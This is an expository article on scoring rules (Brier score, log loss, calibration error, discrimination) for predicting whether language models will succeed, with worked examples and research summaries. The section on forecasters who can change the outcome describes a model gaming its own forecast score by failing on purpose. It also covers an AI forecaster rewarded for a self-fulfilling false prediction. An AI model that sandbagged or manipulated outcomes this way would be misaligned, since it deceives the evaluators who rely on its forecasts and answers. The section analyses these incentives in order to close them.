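# Scoring rules for predictors of language model behavior

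## What a predictor of model behavior forecasts and what a score should reveal

A predictor of model behavior estimates in advance how likely a language model, called the subject model, is to answer a question correctly, finish a task, or give a particular answer. The predictor may be a small statistical classifier, a second language model, a person, or the subject model itself. A language model can solve a difficult problem and then fail an easy one, so users learn little from its average test score about how it will do on the next question. With a forecast for that question, they can pass a doubtful case to a person or a stronger model, or skip a run that will probably fail.

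If a predictor gives a behavior an 80 percent chance of occurring, a single case where it doesn't occur does not refute the forecast, because one in five such cases should turn out that way. A score therefore has to summarize many forecasts, and different summaries can rank the same predictors differently.

### Cases, outcomes and forecasts

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that grades language models together with their predictors, describes the problem with three symbols. A case x is one question or task, represented by the features that the predictor receives. The outcome v is 1 if the subject model succeeds on that case and 0 if it fails. The forecast a(x) is the predictor's estimate of the probability that v = 1 given x. A test set has n cases, and a grade for the predictor summarizes the n pairs of forecast and outcome. The same notation extends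 to forecasts of which answer or behavior a model will produce.

The best possible forecast depends on how one chooses to define success. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so ten tries at one question may bring seven right answers and three wrong ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the expected success rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are right, from the yes-or-no success of a fixed procedure, such as a single deterministic answer or the most common answer among five samples. In the example above, the best forecast of the next try is 0.7, which still misses the outcome by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoid this noise by removing the randomness from the subject model's answers, which leaves each question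 with one fixed outcome.

### What the predictor gets to see

Predictors differ most in what x contains. In the simplest case, it contains the question and nothing from the subject model. Part of the literature calls such a predictor an "assessor". Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Set*. They objected that evaluations end in aggregate figures, which don't show how a particular system will behave on a particular new problem. They proposed training a second model on the test results to estimate the probability of each result for a given system in a given situation, and wanted every deployed AI system to have its own assessor.

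A month later, in *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built what they believed to be the first assessor for language models. It was a random forest, a vote among 100 decision trees, that forecast whether GPT-3 and a family of Google models would correctly reformat items such as dates, names and e-mail addresses. Its simple inputs included the size of the model, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether the text contained digits or dots. Without running GPT-3, it predicted success almost as well as GPT-3's own confidence in its answers. The tasks were narrow and repetitive, so the result is evidence that assessors can work, but weaker evidence that they work in general.

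Later work kept this idea. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines an assessor as an external model that forecasts a subject's success on individual cases from their features. An assessor trained for one subject needs many of that subject's results. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried a generic assessor that also takes the subject's results on a small reference set as input. It did about as well as the specialized assessors on questions like those in its training data, but all of them did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies the approach to agents, which are language models that act through tools, and estimates the difficulty of tasks from 17 benchmarks based on the task descriptions.

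A predictor can also use the subject model's activations, the numerical values its internal units take on as it processes a question. A simple classifier called a probe can learn to make a forecast from these values before the model writes anything. Cencerrado and colleagues compared an assessor, a probe, and the confidence the subject model stated when asked, all on the same questions. They measured how often each gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, where chance is 50 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the assessor did so 85 percent of the time, the probe 80 percent, and stated confidence 50 percent. They then tested the predictors, still trained on trivia, on questions about which country a city lies in. The probe scored 73 percent, the assessor 66 percent, and stated confidence stayed at chance. None of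 the three did much better than chance on arithmetic word problems.

A probe can forecast a model's success well even if the model has no private knowledge of its own limits. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one model's activations to forecast another model's success. On full test sets, these probes mostly did as well as probes trained on the model's own activations. The models succeeded or failed together on roughly three quarters or more of the questions, so a probe could do well by tracking general difficulty. A model's own activations gave a modest advantage only on questions where the two models differed, and only when those questions were factual rather than mathematical.

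When x includes the subject model's answer, the predictor can check it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses one prompt with only the question and another with the question and the response. Pacchiardi and colleagues let PredictaBoard predictors use activations but not answers, partly because a persuasive wrong answer could mislead the predictor and partly because getting the answer means paying to run the model. Scores obtained with and without the answer are not comparable.

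The same distinction applies to forecasts a model makes about itself. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called the two versions P(True) and P(IK). For P(True), the model writes an answer, then sees it again and judges whether it is true. For P(IK), short for "I know", an added classifier sees only the question. To train the classifier, they drew 30 answers to each question; if 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. They noted that such a classifier might learn how hard a question is for anyone, a concern Ashuach and colleagues later took up.

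Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call the two versions after-the-fact and in-advance confidence. In their single-step coding tests, they switched off hidden reasoning in models that have it, because such a model could otherwise solve the whole task in its reasoning before giving its in-advance confidence. A model also does not always predict its own behavior better than another model can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that predicted their own behavior from a record of their past behavior achieved a correlation of 0.19, while an outside model with the same record achieved 0.28.

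### Base accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Base accuracy is the share of test cases on which the subject model succeeds. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly has a base accuracy of 0.90. Base accuracy depends on the subject model and the test, not on the predictor.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor gives a model a 0.80 chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and the model gets 40 right, those forecasts are calibrated. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. A predictor that gives 0.7 to every question the model will get right and 0.6 to every question it will get wrong discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the observed frequencies are 1 and 0.

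In practice, a predictor can have one of these properties without the other. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, meaning that it forecast more successes than it achieved, yet most still distinguished feasible tasks from infeasible ones better than chance. The degree of overconfidence varied widely in *Blind Spots* (2026), where models forecast their own success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. The least overconfident, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41.

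A model's accuracy and a predictor's discrimination can move in opposite directions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B reason at greater length about mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, but the chance that their linear probe ranked a random success above a random failure fell from 78 to 64 percent. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss, so the information was still present, but someone using the linear probe would have had a less reliable warning of the model's failures.

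Discrimination also depends on which cases the test compares. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor forecasts the task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, for every attempt. Across all 20 attempts, it ranks a random success above a random failure 90 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Within either task it performs at chance, because all ten attempts have the same forecast. Such a predictor can help decide which tasks deserve more computing time, but it is useless for deciding whether to stop an attempt already under way. Within tasks, real monitors that used the early part of a run ranked successes above failures only 50 to 55 percent of the time.

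### Four predictors of one model

Suppose a subject model answers 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. It gets 784 of the easy questions right (98 percent) and 116 of the hard ones (58 percent). Overall it gets 900 of 1,000 right, a base accuracy of 0.90, and 84 of its 100 failures are on hard questions. Four predictors make forecasts for the same 1,000 questions.

| Predictor | Forecast, easy questions | Forecast, hard questions | Failures implied by the forecasts | Right calls at a cutoff of 0.5 |
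|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100 | 900 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.58 | 100 | 900 |
| C | 0.999 | 0.95 | 10.8 | 900 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 900 |

A is a constant predictor that gives all 1,000 questions the same probability, 0.90, which is the base accuracy. It is calibrated because calibration compares cases that share a forecast, and the model answers 90 percent of these questions correctly. But A has no discrimination, since it gives the same forecast to easy questions, for which 0.90 is too low, and hard ones, for which it is far too high.

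B is calibrated in both of its groups and separates the questions that usually succeed from those that often fail. Its discrimination is still far from perfect, because it does not separate the 84 hard questions that fail from the 116 that succeed. C ranks the questions in the same order as B, so it discriminates equally well, but its probabilities are much too high. D predicts the same probability for every question, as A does, but that probability is wrong.

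The obvious grading method, which is to turn each forecast into a yes-or-no call and count the correct calls, gives all four predictors the same score. A forecast above 0.5 counts as "will succeed" and one below 0.5 as "will fail". All the forecasts in the table are above 0.5, so every predictor calls success on all 1,000 questions and is right on the same 900. Each scores 90 percent, which is simply the subject model's base accuracy.

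Changing the cutoff does not fix the measure. With a cutoff of 0.75, B's forecasts mark all 200 hard questions as failures. That catches 84 of the 100 real failures, but the number of right calls drops from 900 to 868 because B also flags 116 questions that the model gets right. Switching a group of questions from "will succeed" to "will fail" gains one right call for every failure in the group and loses one for every success, so it helps only where the model fails more than half the time. A capable model may have few such groups, and if a predictor can find none, it can't get more right calls than it would by always predicting success.

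A good score should rank B above both A and C. A and B are both calibrated, but a reviewer with time to check 200 answers would find 84 of the 100 wrong ones by checking those with B's lowest forecasts. With A, the reviewer could only pick at random and would find about 20. Following C's order would lead the reviewer to the same 84 errors as B's, but a manager who used C's probabilities to decide whether the hard questions need a reviewer at all would expect 10 errors among them instead of the actual 84.

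A should rank above D, which assigns zero probability to something that happened 100 times. A gets the overall level right but gives no order, while C gets the order right but not the level, so different users may rank those two differently. Users need more than one number to tell which of these faults a predictor has.

The score should also separate the predictor's merit from the subject model's. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *PredictaBoard* that a model that always succeeds or always fails is highly predictable. If the subject model improved to answer 990 of the 1,000 questions correctly, D's share of correct predictions would rise from 90 to 99 percent without any change to D.

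## Scoring stated probabilities with the Brier score and log loss

All four predictors had the same 90 percent accuracy because accuracy counts every forecast above 0.5 the same, whether it was 0.58 or 0.999. The Brier score and log loss use the stated probability. Both penalize a forecast more the further it was from the outcome, then average the penalties, so lower scores are better.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

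Brier score = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − vᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the forecast and the outcome for case i. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Brier (1950) introduced the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, such as rain and no rain, so his scores ran from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no event, they are exactly twice the modern score.

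Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [vᵢ ln aᵢ + (1 − vᵢ) ln(1 − aᵢ)]

In each case, one of the two terms is multiplied by zero and drops out. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.105 nats if the model succeeds and 2.303 nats if it fails. Some authors use base 2 and report bits instead. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

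### Why an honest forecast scores best

Brier worried that forecasters would hedge. A forecaster may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, and may then state something he doesn't believe. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do this, which statisticians now call a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average.

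The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose the true chance of success is p and the predictor reports a. The penalty is (1 − a)² with probability p and a² with probability 1 − p, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a² = (a − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when a = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report is optimal.

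For log loss, the expected penalty is −p ln a − (1 − p) ln(1 − a). Its slope with respect to a is (a − p) / (a(1 − a)), which is negative when a is below p and positive when a is above it, so the penalty is smallest at a = p. Reporting a instead of p adds p ln(p/a) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) to the expected penalty. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

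Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty is linear in a, so the best report is 1 whenever p is above 0.5. On the worked example, this score ranks the two overconfident predictors, D (0.100) and C (0.102), ahead of the two calibrated ones, B (0.129) and A (0.180).

A simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows the same kind of error. Five invented forecasters predicted how long each of 10,000 products would last. Two of them had the same information, but one used it correctly and the other expected failures too early. The pessimist ranked first under an improper linear score, while the correct forecaster ranked first under two proper scores. Taggart and colleagues also note that when two forecasters both make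 the best use of what they know, a strictly proper rule gives the better expected score to the one who knows more.

### Calibration error, resolution and base-rate variance

A single Brier score combines several components. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them, and the proof above contains most of the algebra needed to do so.

Sort the cases into groups that share a forecast. Group k has nₖ cases, the forecast aₖ, and the observed success rate oₖ. Within the group, outcomes behave like draws with probability oₖ, so the mean squared error is (aₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaging over all the groups gives

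Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − oₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/n) oₖ(1 − oₖ).

Now let b be the base accuracy. The total variance of the outcomes is b(1 − b). It equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them, so the second sum is b(1 − b) − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − b)². Substituting this gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is calibration error, the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gap instead. The second is resolution, which grows as the predictor sorts cases into groups with more widely differing success rates. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. The third is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on the subject model and the test. Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, although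 a high "reliability" means poor calibration.

A constant predictor that reports the base accuracy b has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores b(1 − b). In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. On his scale, which doubles the score, the best constant forecast, 0.3, scored 0.42, and the forecasters' actual predictions scored 0.19. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this dependence on b makes raw Brier scores awkward for comparing predictors of different language models. Skill scores are the usual correction.

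Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter way to derive the same three terms, and it works with any score. The method replaces each of the predictor's forecasts with the success rate observed for that forecast. Calibration error is the amount by which this recalibration improves the score. Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant predictor. The third term is the constant predictor's own score.

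For log loss, the squared distances become Kullback–Leibler divergences, and b(1 − b) becomes the entropy −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b), which is the log loss of the constant predictor. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in this way. He also connected resolution with information by showing that a forecaster who could imitate another's forecasts by blurring or randomizing their own has at least as much resolution as the other. B could imitate A by ignoring the difference between easy and hard questions, but A has no way to imitate B.

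The split needs enough cases per group. A predictor that gives each of 1,000 questions a different probability creates 1,000 groups of one, each with an observed success rate of 0 or 1. Resolution then reaches its maximum, even if the forecasts are random, and the calibration error equals the whole Brier score. The common remedy is to pool similar forecasts into bins, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score. Siegert traces the mismatch to the spread of forecasts inside each bin.

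### Scoring the four predictors

The worked example has only two kinds of question, so the split is exact.

| Predictor | Brier score | Calibration error (Brier) | Resolution (Brier) | Log loss, nats | Calibration error (log loss) | Resolution (log loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.0644 | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.111 |
| C | 0.0921 | 0.0277 | 0.0256 | 0.369 | 0.154 | 0.111 |
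| D | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

The success rate is 0.08 above the base accuracy on the 800 easy questions and 0.32 below it on the 200 hard ones, so B's resolution is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256. Subtracting this from the base-rate variance of 0.0900 leaves 0.0644.

B scores best and D scores worst under both rules. A also beats C under both, although C ranks the questions as well as B does. C has the same resolution as B, but its overconfidence worsens its score slightly more than its resolution improves it. Under the Brier score, nearly all of the penalty for overconfidence comes from the hard questions.

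It makes sense to look at a predictor's resolution before discarding it for a poor total score. A has a better total than C, and it could be the right choice for a user who takes the probabilities at face value. A user with some past results can turn C into B by replacing 0.999 with 0.98 and 0.95 with 0.58, but no such relabeling improves A.

The log-loss column can also be interpreted in terms of information, an approach that *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory* (Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen, 2010) develops for flood and river forecasts. Someone who knows only the base accuracy starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty per question. B's forecasts remove 0.16 bits. C's forecasts also remove 0.16 bits but add 0.22 bits of wrong information, so a user who believes them ends up worse off than one who knows only the base accuracy.

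### Confident mistakes and clipping

The largest possible penalty for one case is 1 under the Brier score. Log loss has no upper limit. When a failure occurs, the loss is 2.3 nats if the forecast was 0.9, 4.6 if it was 0.99 and 6.9 if it was 0.999. A single failure after a forecast of exactly 1 makes the average loss infinite, regardless of the other results, and D had 100 such failures.

Weijs and colleagues accept that log loss gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of certainty that turns out wrong, because such a forecast, taken literally, has misled its user without limit. They add that forecasters rarely mean certainty literally, and that users usually read it as "very likely".

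Evaluators avoid infinite scores by clipping, which means moving extreme forecasts to a fixed limit before scoring them. D's score then depends on the limit. It is 0.69 with a limit of 0.999, 0.47 with 0.99, and 0.325 with 0.90, where clipping makes D's forecasts identical to A's. A log loss for a predictor that issues zeros and ones means little unless the evaluator also reports the limit.

Clipping also weakens the incentive to report honestly. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, a predictor that believes 0.9999 gets the same score for reporting 0.9999 or 1, so the honest report is still optimal but no longer uniquely so. If the program raises very small probabilities without lowering very large ones, the predictor does strictly better by exaggerating its confidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the log score in *ALPHABET*, their system for training language models to forecast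 events, has a probability floor and is not exactly proper for this kind of reason.

The rules also differ when a predictor is not certain. On easy questions, C puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000, but the true chance is 1 in 50. This mistake accounts for 1 percent of C's calibration error under the Brier score and 21 percent under log loss. The Brier score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is only 0.019, whereas log loss also depends on their ratio, which is 20.

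### When failures are rare and costly

That difference is the main argument for log loss when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of cases, and one predictor puts the risk at 0.1 percent while another puts it at 10 percent. Under the Brier score, the first does worse than a forecast of 1 percent by 0.00008 on average and the second by 0.0081, a hundred times as much. Under log loss, the figures are 0.014 and 0.071, a ratio of five. Both rules penalize the overestimate more, but the Brier score hardly penalizes the underestimate.

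The Brier score also barely separates a predictor that forecasts the correct failure rate from one that forecasts no failures. At a base accuracy of 0.99, a predictor that always forecasts 0.99 scores 0.0099, and one that always forecasts 1 scores 0.0100. Log loss separates them more, with scores of 0.056 and 0.070 when forecasts are clipped at 0.999.

One argument for the Brier score is that mistakes in the test data affect it less than they affect log loss. Suppose the subject model answers correctly, but a faulty answer key marks it wrong, and the predictor had given a 0.9999 probability of a correct answer. The log loss penalty is 9.2 nats, as much as B loses on 43 average questions, while the Brier penalty is almost exactly 1, as much as B loses on about 16. When a test contains only a handful of failures, log loss can depend heavily on one or two of them, and an evaluator may rank predictors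 by their luck on those cases.

The Brier score also has a direct interpretation in terms of cost when users can pay to check an answer before relying on it. Let c be the cost of a check divided by the cost of an undetected failure for a given user. A sensible user checks whenever the forecast chance of failure is above c. If users' values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average expense is half the Brier score plus half the failure rate. The failure rate is the same for every predictor, so the predictor with the lowest Brier score saves these users the most. Weijs and colleagues mention this interpretation but see it as a reason for caution, because it makes the Brier score a measure of value to a particular group of users.

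Where failures are costly, users' thresholds for checking are not spread evenly. A check may cost only a few percent as much as a failure, and then all that matters is which side of that low threshold each forecast falls on. Suppose a check catches every failure and costs 4 percent as much as one. Over the 1,000 questions, users of A check everything and spend the equivalent of 40 failures. Users of B or C check only the hard questions, and their total is 24, including the 16 failures they miss on easy questions. If a check costs 6 percent instead, the totals are 60 with A and 28 with B. C goes from tying with B for the lowest total to tying with D for the highest, at 100, because its 5 percent risk for hard questions is now below the threshold and its users check nothing.

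Log loss weights users at each value of c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user with c = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with c = 0.5. This better suits someone guarding against expensive failures, but it gives just as much weight to users at the other extreme, for whom a check costs nearly as much as a failure. An evaluator who knows the real costs can choose weights to match them and still have a proper rule.

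Weijs and colleagues would leave costs out of the score when the aim is to build or tune a forecasting model. They argue that a model tuned to one set of users learns a hidden decision rule and discards information that other users need, so they prefer log loss for this purpose. They would consider value to users when someone is deciding whether a forecasting system is worth paying for. The distinction is useful here too, but it does not solve the problem of faulty labels. For rare failures, it is sensible to report both the Brier score and log loss, with the clipping limit used for log loss, and to look at individual cases if the two scores disagree.

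### Proper rules as training rewards

All strictly proper rules have the same best answer. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still matters which one a developer uses for training. Their questions were about world events, such as whether a candidate would win an election or whether inflation would reach a certain level, and none were about language model behavior.

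The researchers built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and kept 965 for testing. For each question, the language model GPT-OSS-120B read only articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned about them, and stated a probability. The researchers then trained five copies by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The copies differed only in their reward. One used the log score, one the Brier score, and one the spherical score, another standard proper rule. The other two used rules from a family of proper rules with adjustable weights. Beta(8,8) gives the most weight to probabilities near 0.5, and Beta(2,8) to low ones.

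All five copies improved on the original model, whose Brier score was 0.186. A constant forecast at the test set's base rate of 28.5 percent would have scored 0.204. The copies trained on the Brier and log scores reached 0.165, and the Beta(8,8) copy was the weakest at 0.173. The Brier-trained copy was best at separating events from non-events, with an AUROC of 0.751 against 0.741 for the log-trained copy. The log-trained copy had the lowest ECE, at 0.043 against 0.057 for the Brier-trained copy. The amount the copies wrote varied by a factor of about seven, so they did not use equal amounts of computing.

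Some of these differences came from chance variation in a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and average AUROC was identical. Average ECE was still lower with log training (0.043 against 0.066), but one log-trained run had an ECE of 0.063, within the range of the Brier-trained runs. They also fitted a statistical model that divides forecasting error into bias, missing information and random noise, and it showed a more stable difference. Brier training gave forecasts with more information about the outcome, while log training gave forecasts with less bias and noise, and this held in the repeated runs. These results give only weak support for choosing either rule based on its overall score.

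*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller comparison that does concern language model behavior. It compares two classifiers that judged whether a 7-billion-parameter model's answers were correct, one trained with log loss and the other with the Brier score. Both saw the question and the model's full response. On the kind of question used in training, they performed almost equally, each with a Brier score of 0.22. On six other datasets, the classifier trained with log loss had the better average Brier score, 0.27 against 0.32 for the one trained on the Brier score itself. Their AUROCs were close, at 0.58 and 0.60, which suggests that they differed mostly in calibration.

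A training algorithm can also undo a rule's properness. A popular method, GRPO, samples several forecasts for the same question, subtracts the average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Ye and colleagues show that subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the spread can change which probability the training favors. For example, if a model's forecasts vary slightly around a correct value of 0.9, small changes in the forecast alter the Brier reward nine times as much after a failure as after a success. Dividing by the spread cancels that difference, so failures lose most of their influence. By the formula Ye and colleagues derive, training then pushes the forecast toward about 0.99. In their experiments on world events, the division made the probabilities worse and left the accuracy of the top choice nearly unchanged. Turtel and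 colleagues omitted the division for the same reason.

### Forecasters who can change the outcome

The proofs of properness treat p as fixed while the forecaster chooses a. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the event. A separate classifier that reads a question and never communicates with the subject model satisfies this assumption. The assumption can fail if a developer shows the forecast to the subject model or gives extra computing time to cases with low forecasts, and it clearly fails when a model forecasts its own success.

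The expected Brier score of an honest forecast is p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of the event, so it is zero when p is 0 or 1. Suppose the subject model forecasts its own success on one of the hard questions in the worked example. If it tries, it has a 58 percent chance of success, and an honest forecast scores 0.24 on average. If it writes nonsense and forecasts 0, it scores 0. By doing this on all 1,000 questions, it could get a perfect Brier score and a perfect log loss with honest, perfectly calibrated forecasts.

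Damani and colleagues close this loophole by also rewarding correct answers. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is still p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. On the hard question, the expected reward is 0.34 for trying and 0 for failing deliberately.

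With log loss in place of the Brier score, the same reward favors failing the hard question on purpose. Trying earns 0.58 for correctness and loses 0.68 for uncertainty, a total of −0.10. Failing on purpose also scores higher for any other answer with less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the largest amount by which the penalty after a success can exceed the penalty after a failure at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score, that amount is 1. For log loss it has no limit, because the penalty after a success grows without bound as the forecast approaches zero. No finite reward for correctness is therefore enough for every case. Clipping forecasts at 0.001 and 0.999 would cap the amount at 6.9, and a reward of 7 per correct answer would then suffice.

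In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1 percent and 0.03. As the theorem predicts, the model did not improve its calibration by failing on purpose. The incentive to try is weak on very hard questions, though, because raising the chance of success from 0 to 10 percent adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17. The method also needs an outcome that the developer wants. If the forecast is about which of two equally acceptable answers a model will give, there is no correct answer to reward.

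A forecaster with no direct control over an outcome may still influence it through the people who read the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that strictly proper rules can then reward the forecaster for manipulating the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studied how far such forecasts are from the truth. It defines an honest forecast as one that still matches the forecaster's belief after it is made public.

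In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if a run seems likely, so a forecast of a run makes one more likely. Under the formula assumed for the readers' reaction, three forecasts are honest, meaning that they match the probability of a run after they are announced: 10, 60 and 90 percent. The best of these, 10 and 90 percent, both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Announcing that a run is certain raises its real probability to 94.6 percent and scores 0.054, so the Brier score rewards a false forecast that also makes a run more likely.

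The error is smaller when the forecast has less influence. Suppose that raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the true probability by 2, and that the only honest forecast is 70 percent. Reporting about 77 percent then gives the best expected Brier score, and the true probability becomes about 71 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the single honest forecast is not the best-scoring one. For yes-or-no events, they can design rules that keep the error as small as desired, but only by making the stakes enormously larger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

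They find that changing the training procedure is a better remedy. If the outcomes stay fixed while the forecaster adjusts its forecasts, the forecaster gains nothing from influencing the outcomes, and repeating the process leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. For a model that predicts itself, an evaluator can apply the same idea by collecting the model's answers in separate runs that never mention forecasting, then asking for its forecasts. This works only if the model has not already learned, from earlier training on its own forecasts, to fail in predictable ways.

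## Measuring calibration and discrimination separately

The Brier score and log loss each combine calibration and discrimination in one number. This is why predictors A and C have nearly equal Brier scores, even though A lacks discrimination and C is overconfident. To tell these faults apart, evaluators usually also report the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures calibration, and the AUROC, which measures discrimination.

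### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, an evaluator sorts the cases into bins by forecast, for example one bin for forecasts from 0 to 0.1, another for 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. In each bin, the evaluator takes the gap between the average forecast and the share of cases that succeeded. ECE is the average of these gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |āₖ − oₖ|

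Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, āₖ their average forecast and oₖ their success rate.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, write the same quantity in terms of counts, which makes it easy to compute by hand. In each bin, they compare the sum of the forecasts with the number of successes. C's 800 forecasts of 0.999 add up to 799.2, but the model had 784 successes, a gap of 15.2. Its 200 forecasts of 0.95 add up to 190, but the model had 116 successes, a gap of 74. The two gaps total 89.2 successes in 1,000 cases, so C's ECE is 0.089. D's forecasts add up to 1,000, but the model had 900 successes, so D's ECE is 0.10. For A and B, the forecasts in every bin add up to exactly the observed number, so both have an ECE of 0.

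Some evaluators square the gaps before averaging them and take the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √[Σ (nₖ/n)(āₖ − oₖ)²]

If each bin holds a single forecast value, the sum inside the root is the calibration term of Murphy's decomposition. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. C is off by 0.019 on the easy questions but by 0.37 on the hard ones, so its RMS error is 0.166, while D's stays at 0.10. ECE ranks C ahead of D, but the RMS version reverses that order. Neither order is wrong, but anyone comparing published figures should check which version each one uses.

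A reliability diagram plots the same gaps. Each bin becomes a point, with its average forecast on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. B has two points on the diagonal. C has one point just below the diagonal at the far right and another well below it, at a forecast of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.58. The diagram therefore shows that C's miscalibration is almost entirely on the hard questions, which you can't tell from its ECE. The diagram should also give the number of cases behind each point, because a point far from the diagonal may represent only three or four.

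ECE is never smaller than the difference between the average forecast and the base accuracy, and it equals that difference when the gaps in all bins have the same sign. Language models that forecast their own success tend to be overconfident across the whole range of forecasts, so their ECE often equals their average overconfidence.

### How bins and sample size change the result

There is no standard number of bins, and the choice can matter a great deal. Cruz and colleagues use 10, which they describe as common, while *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) cites earlier work that used 15.

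Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a predictor gives the easy questions 0.92, which is too low, and the hard ones 0.82, which is too high. With ten equal bins, the two forecasts fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.096. With five, both fall into the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where the average forecast and the success rate are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. With unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but not raise it, because gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* reports underestimates of this kind with 15 bins for some combinations of model and dataset.

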